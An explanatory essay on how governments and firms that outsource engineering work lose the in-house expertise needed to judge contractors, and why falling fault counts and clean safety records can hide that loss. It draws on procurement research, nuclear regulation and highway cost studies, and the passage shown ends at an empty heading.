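# Why buyers who lose in-house expertise fail to notice the loss

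## What a buyer must know to judge work it does not do itself

Governments and large companies pay outside firms to do much of their technical work, from designing bridges and reactors to writing software. The buyer usually stays responsible for the result, so it has to decide whether the work is good enough to accept. Deciding well takes *oversight competence*, the knowledge and practice needed to tell good work from bad. A buyer can lose this competence as its specialists retire, leave for better pay or spend years away from technical work. The people who remain may not notice the loss, because they have become less able to spot the poor work that would reveal it.

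An imaginary public agency owns several hundred road bridges. Its engineers once designed the bridges. Now a contractor designs new ones, and a small group of agency engineers reads the drawings and calculations, sends back questions, and signs when satisfied. The agency's control over its new bridges depends on those few people. How much do they need to know? The answers from public administration, nuclear regulation and economics do not fully agree.

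### The smart buyer

The American political scientist Donald Kettl, in *Sharing Power*, a 1993 study of government contracting, found that government had largely been a poor judge of the private markets it bought from. He proposed that government become a "smart buyer" that knows what it wants and can judge what it has bought. Vann (2011), in *Institutional Dimensions of the Government's 'Smart Buyer' Problem*, reduces Kettl's argument to three questions a buyer must be able to answer: what to buy, whom to buy from, and what it has bought.

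The bridge agency has to judge whether a river crossing needs a new bridge or a repair, which firm can design it, and whether the firm's design is sound. The last question is the easiest to leave unanswered, because the design arrives whether or not anyone at the agency can read it. Vann adds that a government purchase involves program, contracting and budget offices, each with its own rules and habits, rather than a single buyer. What people in one office know may therefore never reach the person who approves the purchase.

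In testimony to a US House subcommittee, *Contracting Fairness* (2016), Kettl put federal contract spending for 2015 at $439 billion, or 37.6 percent of discretionary spending. He argued that a smart buyer needs smart employees, and that government should close the skill gap among its acquisition staff before it contracts out more. By his count, ineffective contract management was a problem in half of the 32 areas on the Government Accountability Office's list of the federal programs most prone to waste and mismanagement. Better contract management was essential in half of the 24 cases where an area had come off the list. The classification is Kettl's own, and "contract management" covers pricing and paperwork as well as technical judgment, so the count supports the general case for buying well more than any particular view about engineers.

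### The intelligent customer

British nuclear regulation has a more detailed standard. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses companies to run nuclear sites and holds each licensee responsible for safety, including the safety of contractors' work. A licensee must therefore be an "intelligent customer". ONR's guide for inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), defines this as the ability to carry out a series of tasks, which the bridge agency can illustrate.

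| Task in ONR's definition | What it asks of the bridge agency's engineers |
|---|---|
| Understand where and when work is needed | Recognize that a bridge deck is wearing out faster than planned |
| Specify what needs to be done | State the loads and flood levels that the new design must withstand |
| Understand and set suitable standards | Choose a design code and know where it fits the site badly |
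| Supervise and control the work | Ask for the foundation calculations before the rest of the design depends on them |
| Review and evaluate the work | Find a wrong assumption in a calculation that looks complete |
| Accept the work | Sign for the design, or refuse to sign |

The International Atomic Energy Agency's shorter definition, which ONR also prints, is the competence to specify a product or service and then assess whether the delivered item meets the specification. This definition starts after someone has decided to buy, while ONR's starts earlier. The difference matters for an organization that is losing its specialists, because engineers who cannot see that a bridge needs attention will not write a specification for the repair.

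In *The Intelligent Customer*, Jones of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission treats "smart buyer" as another name for an intelligent customer. He asks that a licensee be able to review a contractor's output technically before, during and after its implementation. Kettl, however, used "smart buyer" with a concern for value for public money in purchases of every kind, while the nuclear regulators' concern is safety.

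ONR says the ability must belong to the licensee as a whole, through trained people in named posts, with the board as the ultimate intelligent customer. ONR considers direct employment generally the most secure arrangement but also accepts "embedded" contractors, meaning outside staff who train and work under the licensee's own arrangements. Before construction of a new reactor starts, much of the knowledge of the plant may lie with the company responsible for its design, but ONR does not let the licensee count that company as part of its own core capability. As reasons for caution, ONR lists events and near misses to which decisions about contractors directly contributed, including reactor construction at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout.

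### Why using the product may not reveal its quality

A buyer without specialists can learn which contractors to drop by using their work, but only if use reveals its quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that a buyer can judge a "search good", such as clothing, by inspecting it before purchase, and an "experience good", such as wine, by using it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the "credence good", whose quality the buyer may be unable to establish even after using it.

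Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples of work that is hard for a buyer to judge. In their survey *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a customer still worries after the repair is done and the bill is paid. The economist Winand Emons explains why in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*. If a mechanic replaces brake shoes too early, the new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. A buyer therefore cannot be sure from the outcome alone whether the work was necessary or whether the expert neglected something.

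Much engineering is like this. Engineers design a bridge for the worst flood or the heaviest load it is likely to meet, and in most years neither occurs. A bridge with half the proper safety margin carries everyday traffic as well as one with the full margin. So does a bridge with far more steel than it needs, although the agency has overpaid for it. If a bridge does fail, the cause may be poor maintenance or an overloaded truck rather than the design. The same is true of a nuclear *safety case*, a documented argument, with evidence, that a plant is acceptably safe for a stated use. Most of the accidents it analyzes will never happen at that plant, so years of normal operation provide little evidence about whether the analysis was right.

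Services can work the same way. Kettl's testimony describes US Investigative Services, a company that ran background checks on federal employees. Part of its pay depended on how many clearances it approved. Investigators later found that the company had certified incomplete checks as complete. An agency cannot tell from a certificate whether anyone did the interviews.

The analogy has limits. The economic literature is mostly about fraud, such as unnecessary treatment or bills for work that nobody did, whereas a bridge agency has at least as much to fear from honest mistakes. Also, not all engineering is a credence good. A buyer can measure whether a pump delivers the contracted flow, and can tell at once that a payroll program is faulty if it fails on its first payday.

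The category also depends on who is buying. A brake repair is a credence good to most drivers, but another mechanic could look at the old shoes and tell whether they had worn out. Similarly, the bridge agency's engineers can work through the calculations and judge, before construction, a property that might not become apparent under traffic for fifty years. If the agency loses those engineers, it can no longer tell for itself whether the contractor's next design is as good as the last.

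### How much technical knowledge is enough

In *Remaking Federal Procurement*, Steven Kelman agrees with Kettl that government should be a smart buyer, but disputes the common inference that it must therefore know how to produce what it buys, such as computers or job training. Kelman headed the US Office of Federal Procurement Policy from 1993 to 1997, when the Clinton administration was cutting back procurement rules. He argues that deciding what to buy and on what terms, choosing suppliers and administering the contract take different skills from producing the goods or services, and he thinks agencies should treat those skills as central to their business. When he wrote, the Department of Energy was spending 94 percent of its budget on contracts and NASA 78 percent.

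Kelman sees running a contract as mainly a management job. The person in charge sets goals, measures performance and keeps the contractor in touch with the people who will use the product. He thinks agencies too often gave this job to technical specialists who would rather have done technical work, and who resorted to directing the contractor's staff in detail.

Kelman accepts that a buyer may need technical knowledge at several points, including setting requirements, evaluating proposals and checking cost estimates, but he argues that an agency need not keep doing some of the work itself to preserve that knowledge. The public administration scholar Brinton Milward had argued that, for some services, a government can learn the costs of production only by producing them itself. Kelman replies that recognizing a good idea is easier than having one, and that checking whether a contractor has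 met a target is easier than meeting it. He adds that an agency usually keeps its knowledge of its own activity. Tax officials, for example, know how an audit runs even if none of them can write software. To fill the remaining gaps, he would recruit people with three to five years in industry or pay a separate contractor for advice. Kettl had mocked the use of contractors as advisers, comparing one agency to a car buyer who could not say what a car looks like or should cost. Kelman answers that private companies routinely buy such advice, and that in-house experts often have the wrong specialty.

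His case is strong where performance is visible. One of his examples is a mowing contract that requires grass no higher than half an inch, which anybody with a ruler can enforce. A bridge's resistance to a once-a-century flood can't be checked that way, so somebody has to examine the reasoning behind the design. If an agency that cannot judge reviewers hires an outside one to do this, the reviewer's report is another credence good.

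Kelman and two research assistants interviewed federal staff involved in contracts, and nearly all of the staff found contractors easier to control than government employees. One described a security breach after which the contractor's employee was out of a job within an hour, while the federal employee's case had already taken 30 hours of staff time. The interviews are good evidence that contractors do what the buyer asks, but they leave open whether the staff could tell sound work from unsound.

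In *Maintaining the Government's Ability to Buy Smart*, Wong, Horn and colleagues treat technical staff as much more central to buying weapons and other defense systems. They judged the Department of Defense a competent smart buyer at the time, but expected federal workforce cuts to undermine that competence unless the department kept talented scientists and engineers. Their opinion article forecasts a decline but does not measure one.

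ONR takes a position between these. When a contractor prepares a safety case, the licensee must be able to confirm that the contractor has the right qualifications, follows an appropriate method, and uses correct data and assumptions. Its staff must know enough to understand the limits of the analysis and "to question and challenge the contractor's work". They must also be able to lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator, but they need not be able to perform the detailed analysis. So ONR agrees with Kelman that a buyer can manage without being a producer. They disagree over whether the buyer can bring in the knowledge to challenge the contractor when the need arises, as Kelman would often allow, or must always have it. ONR lets a licensee call in outside experts to help confirm finished work, but only in addition to a standing capability of its own.

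The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have argued that people can learn to discuss a field competently with its practitioners without being able to do the work themselves. They call this "interactional expertise", as distinct from "contributory expertise", the ability to do the work. Collins had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists and could follow and join their technical arguments, though he did no physics himself. If Collins and Evans are right, a bridge agency can employ good reviewers who have never designed a bridge. But people acquire interactional expertise through long immersion in conversation with practitioners, which a management course cannot replace. Interactional expertise is also less than ONR asks for, and a reviewer who can talk fluently about foundations may still miss a wrong soil value in the calculations.

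### The Bell Report of 1962

The worry is older than these terms. In April 1962 David Bell, President Kennedy's budget director, delivered the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development*, usually called the Bell Report. Federally financed research was growing at "a phenomenal rate", according to its covering letter, and private firms and institutions were doing much of it under contract.

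Bell recommended that the government go on relying heavily on contractors, on the condition that it have enough competence of its own to keep their technical advice from becoming, in effect, the technical decision. Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021) reproduces this condition from a later account. Advice can become the decision without any change in formal authority. At the bridge agency, an agency engineer still signs every design, but if nobody there can find a reason to refuse, the contractor has made the decision.

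NASA's administrator, James Webb, sat on Bell's task force, and his own agency faced the problem that same year. According to Lambright's *The NASA-Industry-University Nexus*, NASA generally felt able to direct its contractors, except in electronics. Its specialists expected electronics to account for about 40 percent of the cost of boosters and half the cost of spacecraft. Webb and his deputies decided to set up their own electronics research center. A scholar whom Lambright quotes says they wanted to avoid the trouble the Air Force had when it relied on contractors whose work it could not evaluate.

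Elsewhere in government, the Bell Report found "a serious trend toward eroding the competence" of research establishments, which it blamed partly on contractors competing for the same scarce people. Bell's proposed remedies included higher salaries, looser civil service rules, more authority for laboratory directors, and significant and challenging work for the government's own laboratories. In September 1962 a Defense Science Board (1962) subcommittee examining the military's in-house laboratories reviewed the report and agreed with most of it.

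## How expertise leaves while the accounts show a saving

An agency usually gradually loses its ability to judge contractors as a side effect of ordinary decisions about staff and contracts, each of which saves money or solves a problem at the time.

### From designing bridges to managing contracts

Suppose the bridge agency once had 40 engineers designing its bridges, and the work grew faster than the agency could hire. The obvious answer is to contract out some of the designs. US federal agencies have often had little choice but to use contractors. According to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Contracting for Services* (2001), Congress and successive administrations limited how many people agencies could employ, so agencies hired contractors who in effect served as their staff. Some contractors drew up budgets, wrote rules and supervised other contractors.

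The agency's engineers now spend their days writing scopes of work, comparing bids and approving invoices. The Academy notes, much as Kelman did, that overseeing a contract may take different skills from doing the work. But an engineer who reviews designs also relies on experience of designing, and the new job gives little practice at it.

Experienced staff then leave. State highway officials across the United States blame retirements, competition from private firms and pay gaps for their trouble recruiting and keeping staff (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026). *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Slattery and Nober, 2025) found that the average engineer in charge of a California highway project cost the state $154,000 in salary and benefits, while senior engineers at private firms earned $210,000 to $380,000. Many of the state's engineers also appear to retire soon after they qualify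 for a pension at 50. A bridge engineer who joins the contractor may keep working on the same bridges, but the agency now has to review that engineer's work.

Recruits have little design work to learn on. In the old agency, a graduate would have spent several years designing small bridges while a senior engineer corrected the mistakes, but a graduate who joins now mostly sees the contractor's finished calculations. One official surveyed by Liscow and colleagues wrote that vacancies and the departure of experienced staff made it hard to train new hires, who need time before they can produce contract plans. Another said that newer employees tended to work "by-the-book" because they did not know the plans and specifications well.

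With fewer people able to design or plan, the agency contracts out more. *Too Dependent on Contractors?* (Schooner and Greenspahn, 2008) describes overworked federal procurement officials who did little planning or left it to contractors. Congress had cut the procurement workforce, and more than a decade of cuts and hiring freezes had left no successors in training. Schooner and Greenspahn doubted that the government could fix the shortage quickly, even if it hired every qualified person willing to work for it.

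Congress ordered a large reduction in acquisition staff in the 1990s, even as the Clinton administration was giving buyers more discretion (Schooner, 2001, *Fear of Oversight*). The administration's management reforms also removed many middle managers, who, the Academy notes, had to oversee contracts.

State highway departments show a similar decline over a longer period, with employment falling 20 percent between 1997 and 2021, according to Census figures that Liscow and colleagues compiled. The figure covers all highway employees, so it cannot show how many experienced engineers left. In the survey, though, 88 percent of state officials and 59 percent of contractors called understaffing a concern.

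### Forty engineers after ten years

If 8 percent of the bridge agency's remaining engineers leave each year and it hires nobody, 40 × 0.92<sup>*t*</sup> of the original 40 are left after *t* years. This example also assumes that the agency stopped designing bridges at the start, and that each engineer costs $150,000 a year in salary and benefits.

| Year | Engineers left | Years since they last designed a bridge | Yearly payroll saving |
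|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | $0 |
| 5 | 26 | 5 | about $2.0 million |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | about $3.4 million |

The agency loses about three engineers in the first year and fewer each year after, so no single year looks alarming. By year ten it has lost more than half its engineers, and the 17 who remain last designed a bridge a decade ago.

Hiring can hide the loss. If the agency replaces everyone who leaves, its staffing report still shows 40 engineers after ten years, but only about 17 of them have ever designed a bridge.

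Practice matters because organizations forget. The management scholar Linda Argote and her colleagues studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. They found that a yard's productivity depended much more on its recent output than on the total number of ships it had built, which suggests that experience fades. They estimated that a yard that stopped building would lose nearly all the benefit of its experience within a year. The economist Peter Thompson later used better data and estimated much slower forgetting. Both estimates are for shipbuilding, so neither can be used to calculate how fast a design reviewer's judgment fades.

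Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips, who studied hotels in Cuba, distinguished accidental forgetting from deliberately discarding old habits. They also distinguished losing established knowledge from failing to retain new knowledge. The bridge agency would suffer both kinds of accidental loss. Its engineers lose their skill with methods they once used, and when a contractor solves a new foundation problem, only the contractor retains what was learned.

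### What the budget leaves out

The agency's budget shows the payroll saving in the table every year, but it has no line for the cost of weaker buying. If the agency spends $100 million a year on bridge contracts, a price increase of 3.4 percent would cancel the year-ten saving. But steel prices, wages and the number of bidders also move contract prices by that much, so nobody could tell from the total that poor planning had contributed.

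Some of the damage happens before there is a contract to monitor. *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Nober and Slattery, 2024) explains that contractors bid more when a highway department's plans lack detail, because they face more risk. The higher bid becomes the contract price, so an agency that tracks only cost overruns, meaning spending above the contract price, will miss the increase.

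The National Academy of Public Administration observes that when agencies compare the cost of contractors and government staff, they also usually leave out the cost of running the purchase itself, including disputes with losing bidders and the delays they cause. Kamarck notes in *The Government Reform Series* that the US government keeps no official count of the people working for it on contracts, though estimates run as high as 7.6 million. A government can therefore report a smaller workforce while the number of people working for it grows.

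### What outsourcing really saves

Outsourcing can still make sense. A single agency might need an expert in suspension cables once in twenty years, and it would waste money by employing one throughout. A firm that works for many agencies can keep the same expert busy and in practice.

Schooner and Greenspahn argue that contractors can supply many people quickly after a hurricane or at the start of a war, and that the government need not keep those people on the payroll in quiet years. Contractors can also pay market salaries for scarce skills and change their workforce faster than the civil service can. If the government needs the work for only a few months, a contractor with a high hourly rate may still cost less than a permanent employee, who also brings pension and health costs. Kamarck adds that a network of outside organizations is often better at work that needs experiment and innovation,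 such as scientific research.

It is less clear how often outsourcing saves money overall. The Academy cites a 1994 report from the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, which concluded that a number of service contracts might have cost more than doing the work in-house. Schooner and Greenspahn think saving money should not be the main reason to outsource, and they blame poor contract management for most of its problems. That makes the state of the contract management workforce more important. Liscow (2026), in *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?*, advises states to be especially hesitant about outsourcing project planning.

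### Comparing federal buyers

Researchers look for the hidden cost by comparing strong buyers with weak ones, which is difficult because strong buyers often buy the hardest things. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) combined US federal contract records for 2010 to 2015 with a survey in which employees rated the quality of their own unit's work. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission came out as the most competent agencies, and the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice as the least. Yet Veterans Affairs and Justice had shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. A minister or auditor who ranked agencies by their overruns would therefore have rewarded the less competent ones.

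Decarolis and colleagues therefore looked for changes in competence that were unrelated to the difficulty of the contracts. They used the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and other office staff, because an unexpected death can disrupt an office whatever it is buying. They found that weaker offices suffered more disruption. From these deaths they estimated that raising competence by one standard deviation, roughly the step from an average office to one better than five-sixths of the others, cut days of delay by 23 percent, cost overruns by 29 percent and the number of contract renegotiations by half.

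The study supports the view that good buyers get better results, but it is weaker evidence about technical expertise. Cooperation among colleagues seemed to explain more of the effect than anything else, and the method could not isolate the effect of skills. Staff rated their own units' work, and those who can no longer spot faults may rate it highly for that reason. The estimates of avoidable delay also differ between versions. *Bureaucratic competence and procurement outcomes* (Decarolis and Iossa, 2018) estimates that the government would have avoided 7.2 million days of delay over the period if every office had matched the top tenth, but the 2020 version puts the figure at 4.8 million.

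Another large federal study seems to show the opposite. Its abstract, quoted in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *Oversight of cost overruns does not always help* (2019), describes 262,857 projects and a rule that requires active oversight only above a certain budget. Projects subject to oversight had delays 6.1 to 13.8 percent longer and overruns 1.4 to 1.6 percent larger. The harm was greatest where, among other things, the contractor had no experience of public projects.

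The two results are compatible. The rule changed how much oversight a project received, while Decarolis and colleagues estimated the effect of having a more capable office. An official who does not understand a project can still demand reports and hold up approvals. Delay is also an ambiguous measure of harm, because an official who finds a cracked weld and has it replaced causes a delay too. Neither study measured whether the finished work was sound.

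### Hospitals and highways

Ian Kirkpatrick, Andrew Sturdy and colleagues studied 120 English trusts, the public bodies that run National Health Service hospitals, over four years. Trusts that spent more on management consultants tended to be less efficient. Struggling hospitals may be more likely to call in consultants, which would explain some of this pattern. A hospital buying management advice is also in a different position from a bridge agency buying a design, so the study is mainly evidence against the assumption that paying for outside expertise makes up for what an organization lacks.

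The highway research is more relevant to the bridge agency's problem. Liscow and colleagues surveyed 123 state highway officials and 211 contractors, and collected costs for comparable road-resurfacing projects in all 50 states. In the 2024 analysis, states that rated their employees "neither low nor high quality" paid almost 30 percent more per mile than states that rated them "moderately high quality". States that reported more concern about the cost of consultants also paid more.

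Respondents suggested ways consultants might raise costs. One official said that consultants had to err on the side of caution in every design and so could not accept any chance of failure. A contractor complained that outside inspectors asked him for his quantities so that their own figures would match. Contractors have an interest in complaining about inspectors, but if an inspector copies the contractor's figures, the buyer is paying for someone who doesn't check them.

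Officials saw the staff shortage more readily than its effect on prices. They ranked agency capacity low among the causes of high costs, according to SSTI's *Investments in DOT staff can lower project costs* (2023), a transportation policy group's account of the research. Contractors were more likely to see the effect, and in 57 percent of states they pointed to the agency's planning as a cause of high costs.

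The national comparison cannot establish causation, because states differ in many ways besides their staff. Few of the 79 survey answers that Liscow and colleagues tested had a clear statistical link with cost. In Liscow's 2026 presentation, one more highway employee per thousand residents is associated with 26 percent lower costs, but the estimate behind that figure is not statistically significant by the usual standards.

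### What California lost when engineers retired

California's transportation department, Caltrans, offers a better test because its records link each project to the engineers who ran it. The project head is responsible from planning to completion, and the construction head deals with the contractor during building. Liscow and colleagues measured an engineer's quality by how far their pay exceeded the amount predicted from job title and year. This measure is crude, but Caltrans follows a rigid pay schedule with raises for experience and performance, so unusually high pay probably reflects one or the other.

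Across about 1,700 Caltrans projects, having a project head at the 75th percentile of quality rather than the 25th was associated with a 14 percent lower cost, or $384,000 on a typical project. This compares stronger and weaker state engineers, although Pew Charitable Trusts describes it as the difference between state engineers and consultants. Caltrans managers told the researchers that they preferred to give complex projects to experienced people, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate. If they had instead given the best engineers the easiest projects, that could have produced the lower cost even if engineer quality had no effect.

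Better construction heads reduced overruns somewhat but had no clear effect on total cost unless a strong project head had planned the work. By the time construction starts, the plans and the winning bid have determined most of the price. An agency that keeps good site inspectors but loses its planners could therefore report acceptable overruns on bridges that were already too expensive when it signed the contract.

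Liscow and colleagues found that when an additional 1 percent of a Caltrans district's engineers retired, the average cost of projects awarded that year rose by 4.3 percent, and the projects took about 12 days longer. For the median project, the cost increase was only 2.3 percent and could have been due to chance, so a few large projects may account for much of the average increase.

Senior engineers tend to run the largest projects, which may explain how losing one engineer in a hundred could raise costs by 4.3 percent. In a simulation where less able engineers took over the largest projects, costs rose by 6.2 percent. They rose by 2.8 percent when the retirees' projects were drawn at random from the largest quarter. Some of the real increase may also come from the heavier workload on those who stayed. Hiring could relieve that workload faster than it could replace the lost experience.

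Liscow and colleagues calculated that if 1 percent of Caltrans engineers statewide, about 60 people, retired, this would save $14.4 million in pay and benefits and add $80.2 million to project costs. The calculation applies the average increase to every project and leaves out pensions and the cost of hiring replacements. Even if the true increase were a quarter as large, it would exceed the saving. The $14.4 million would appear in the payroll, while the $80.2 million would be spread across the state's highway contracts and could be estimated only by comparing twelve districts over many years.

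## Why a weaker reviewer produces a cleaner record

The bridge agency already has a simpler figure than the California estimates, the number of faults its engineers find in the contractor's designs each year. That number falls when the contractor's work improves, but it also falls when the agency's engineers miss more faults. Managers who see it fall will probably conclude that the work has improved.

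### Faults found and faults missed

The number of faults a review finds depends on how many the work contains and on the *detection rate*, the share that reviewers find. An *escaped fault* is one that reviewers miss and that remains in the accepted work.

faults found = faults present × detection rate

escaped faults = faults present × (1 − detection rate)

*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (Kläs, Nakao and colleagues, 2008) uses the first equation to model reviews of space software. It estimates the equation's two terms separately because they depend on different factors. Time pressure and inexperienced developers lead to more faults in the work, while experienced reviewers and good tools raise the share that a review finds.

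Suppose the bridge agency's engineers once found 60 percent of the faults in a year's designs, and ten years later find 20 percent. Meanwhile, the contractor has become less careful, and its designs contain 150 faults a year instead of 100. These figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Faults present | Detection rate | Faults found | Escaped faults |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 40 |
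| Ten years later | 150 | 0.2 | 30 | 120 |

The agency's records show half as many faults, but three times as many end up in the finished bridges.

If managers still assume a detection rate of 0.6, they will infer from the 30 faults found that the designs contained only 50 (30 ÷ 0.6), of which 20 escaped. They will believe that the contractor is making half as many mistakes as before, when it is actually making 50% more. The true number of escaped faults is 120, six times their estimate.

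The number of reported faults would have fallen even if the contractor's work had stayed the same, because reviewers who find 20 percent of 100 faults report 20 and miss 80. The detection rate is a third of its old level, so the designs would have to contain 300 faults before the agency found 60 again.

Detection rates do differ this much in software. *Tuning for Software Analytics* (2016) cites an expert panel's conclusion that manual reviews find about 60 percent of defects. It also cites estimates of around 50 percent for full Fagan inspections, a formal team review, and 21 percent for less structured ones. Those figures compare review methods, though, and don't track a team losing its skill. Kläs and colleagues also warn that rates vary too much with circumstances for one organization to use another's.

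An agency can estimate the share of faults its reviewers miss by planting known faults or comparing what two reviewers find, but ordinary review records contain only the faults that somebody noticed. According to Kläs and colleagues, many companies lack enough past data and so rely on expert opinion alone. Their method combines data with expert opinion. In their case study, its average error was 29.6 percent, compared with 76.5 percent for the best model that used only data. Expert judgment helped a good deal, but an agency that has lost its experts would have to ask its remaining engineers how much they miss.

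According to *Facing the Facts* (2008), a paper about spreadsheet errors, a tester finding no defects can be good or bad news, depending on the developer's record, the tester's efficiency and the software's history. A manager who has only the tester's report cannot tell which it is.

### Reading the counts at American reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects power reactors through four regional offices. The Government Accountability Office's report *Nuclear Power* (2013) compared their results from 2000 to 2012. The western office recorded 153.6 findings of very low risk per reactor, and the southeastern office 57.1. Either the western reactors had more problems or the western inspectors recorded a larger share of them.

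GAO checked NRC officials' explanations for the gap against the data, and ownership fitted better than inspection time or reactor age. In the southeast, 94 percent of reactors belonged to companies that ran several plants and could share lessons among them, compared with 24 percent in the west. Inspection time did not account for the gap, because the western office recorded 8.1 findings per thousand hours of inspection and the southeastern office 3.5. Age did not explain it either, as the southeastern reactors were older on average.

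Some NRC officials, including inspectors in the western region, believed that the western office simply pursued minor findings more aggressively. The number of serious findings, which NRC headquarters helps review, gives this view some support. The two regions differed little, with 2.2 per reactor in the west and 1.9 in the southeast, and a larger gap might have appeared if the western plants had been in much worse condition. But the NRC had not fully analyzed the causes of the regional differences, so GAO concluded that the NRC did not know whether its offices were applying the rules consistently.

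The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Nuclear Power Reactor Inspection Issue Screening* (2021) noted a large fall in recorded findings in 2020, during the pandemic, and suggested that suspended requirements, deferred inspections and reporting delays may have contributed. Inspectors also spent less time at the plants that year, though their total inspection hours were similar to those in 2018, according to the office's *Audit of the NRC's Pandemic Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* (2021). That audit called the effect of such changes on inspection results unclear. A manager who saw steady hours and fewer findings could have concluded that the plants had become safer.

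Researchers can try to correct for violations that inspectors miss, but a manager reading an annual total does not. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) used more than a thousand NRC inspections to model the rate of violations, allowing for those that inspectors did not detect and those that persisted from one inspection to the next. He also studied how detection rates varied.

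The ambiguity of a clean record matters most when an agency uses past findings to decide how much to inspect. In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted for a reform that, together with other changes made or proposed, cuts routine inspection hours by 38 percent. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) justified the reform partly on the grounds that the average number of serious findings a year had been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014. The staff credited much of the decline to modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous, and some of it to changed thresholds for security findings. An NRC fact sheet, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, adds that inspections in several areas took significant resources but led to very few findings or safety benefits. An area may have few findings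 because it is safe or because inspectors are bad at spotting problems there.

The staff also looked at scrams, or rapid reactor shutdowns, because scram data leave little to interpretation. Since 2020, reactors have had about half as many scrams a year as in the program's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. This is better evidence of improvement than the findings, because a reactor shuts down regardless of how skilled its inspectors are. The count of minor findings will become harder to compare with earlier years because the reform changes the threshold for recording them. The NRC expects "fewer documented findings" as a result.

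### How contractors respond to weaker review

The bridge example assumed that the contractor became less careful as review weakened. Game theorists have studied when that would benefit the party under inspection. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies one such model to arms control. A party that breaks the rules gains *d* if it escapes detection and loses *b* if caught, while a party that complies gains and loses nothing. If the chance of detection is *p*, breaking the rules brings an average return of (1 − *p*)*d* − *pb*, so complying is better whenever *p* is greater than *d*/(*b* + *d*).

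Suppose the bridge contractor can save $10,000 by skipping an independent check of its calculations, but will end up $20,000 worse off if the agency finds out. Skipping the check then benefits the contractor on average only if the chance of detection is below one-third. The contractor would lose an average of $8,000 if that chance were 60 percent, but gain an average of $4,000 if it were 20 percent.

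The model describes deliberate cheating by someone who knows the odds, but most design faults are probably honest mistakes. A contractor may also take care because of its reputation, its legal liability or its engineers' professional pride. But careful checking takes time, and a contractor can notice when the client's questions become fewer and easier. The contractor also learns less from its mistakes if nobody sends them back. So weaker review plausibly leads to more faults, but the rise from 100 to 150 is an assumption.

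Experimental evidence suggests that firms respond to the quality of checking. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. When the researchers changed the auditors' incentives for some plants, those auditors reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were over the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The original auditors had a conflict of interest, whereas the bridge agency's reviewers lack skill, but in both cases a firm can expect poor work to pass.

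Good inspection can also produce a short list of faults, because it deters them. Avenhaus recounts a complaint by Munich's city treasurer that ticket inspectors on public transport collected only about half their cost in fines. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and there would be no fines. Similarly, suppose the bridge agency's reviewers found 75 percent of faults, and the contractor had become so careful that its designs contained only 40. The reviewers would find 30, as many as the weak reviewers in the table, but 10 faults would escape instead of 120.

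Researchers who compare inspected sites face the same difficulty. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear*, a study of safety incidents at French power stations, points out that the care taken at a plant and how closely it is monitored influence each other. Plant managers must declare incidents to the safety authority, but some go unnoticed, and managers may have reasons not to report others. A plant that declares few incidents may therefore be well run, poorly monitored, or run by managers who are reluctant to report.

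### What ten years without an accident can show

The agency could ignore the fault counts and check whether its bridges have failed. Suppose weak review raises the annual chance of a serious failure among its new bridges from 1 percent to 3 percent. These figures are also invented, and the calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next.

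| Yearly chance of a serious failure | Chance of ten years without one |
|---|---:|
| 1 percent | 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 90 percent |
| 3 percent | 0.97<sup>10</sup> ≈ 74 percent |

A clean decade is likely in both cases, and only about 1.2 times as likely with the lower risk (0.90 ÷ 0.74). A manager who started out thinking the two risks equally probable should therefore raise the chance of the lower one only from 50 to 55 percent. It would take about 113 clean years to favor the lower risk by a factor of ten.

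A failure would be more informative, but still not conclusive. The chance of at least one failure in ten years is about 26 percent at the higher risk and 10 percent at the lower, so seeing one would favor the higher risk by a factor of about 2.7.

Pooling records makes a higher risk of failure easier to detect if the organizations are alike. Ten agencies, each with a 1 percent yearly risk of failure, have a 37 percent chance of getting through a decade without any failures. At 3 percent each, the chance is only 5 percent. But if only one of the ten has lost its engineers, the pooled record will barely change.

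Even a national record may be too short to reveal a higher risk of very rare accidents. The NRC's fact sheet cites "25 years of safe operations", or about 2,500 reactor-years for a fleet of about 100 reactors. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident per year, the chance of having none in that period would be 78 percent. At three times the risk, it would still be 47 percent.

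The NRC staff counted accident precursors, which are events or equipment problems that bring a reactor closer to an accident. Precursors are more frequent than accidents, so a trend in them shows up sooner. The staff found that the yearly number had fallen by about 60 percent over 25 years. However, some precursors are faults in idle safety equipment, and these are counted only if somebody discovers them.

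### Where weak review soon shows

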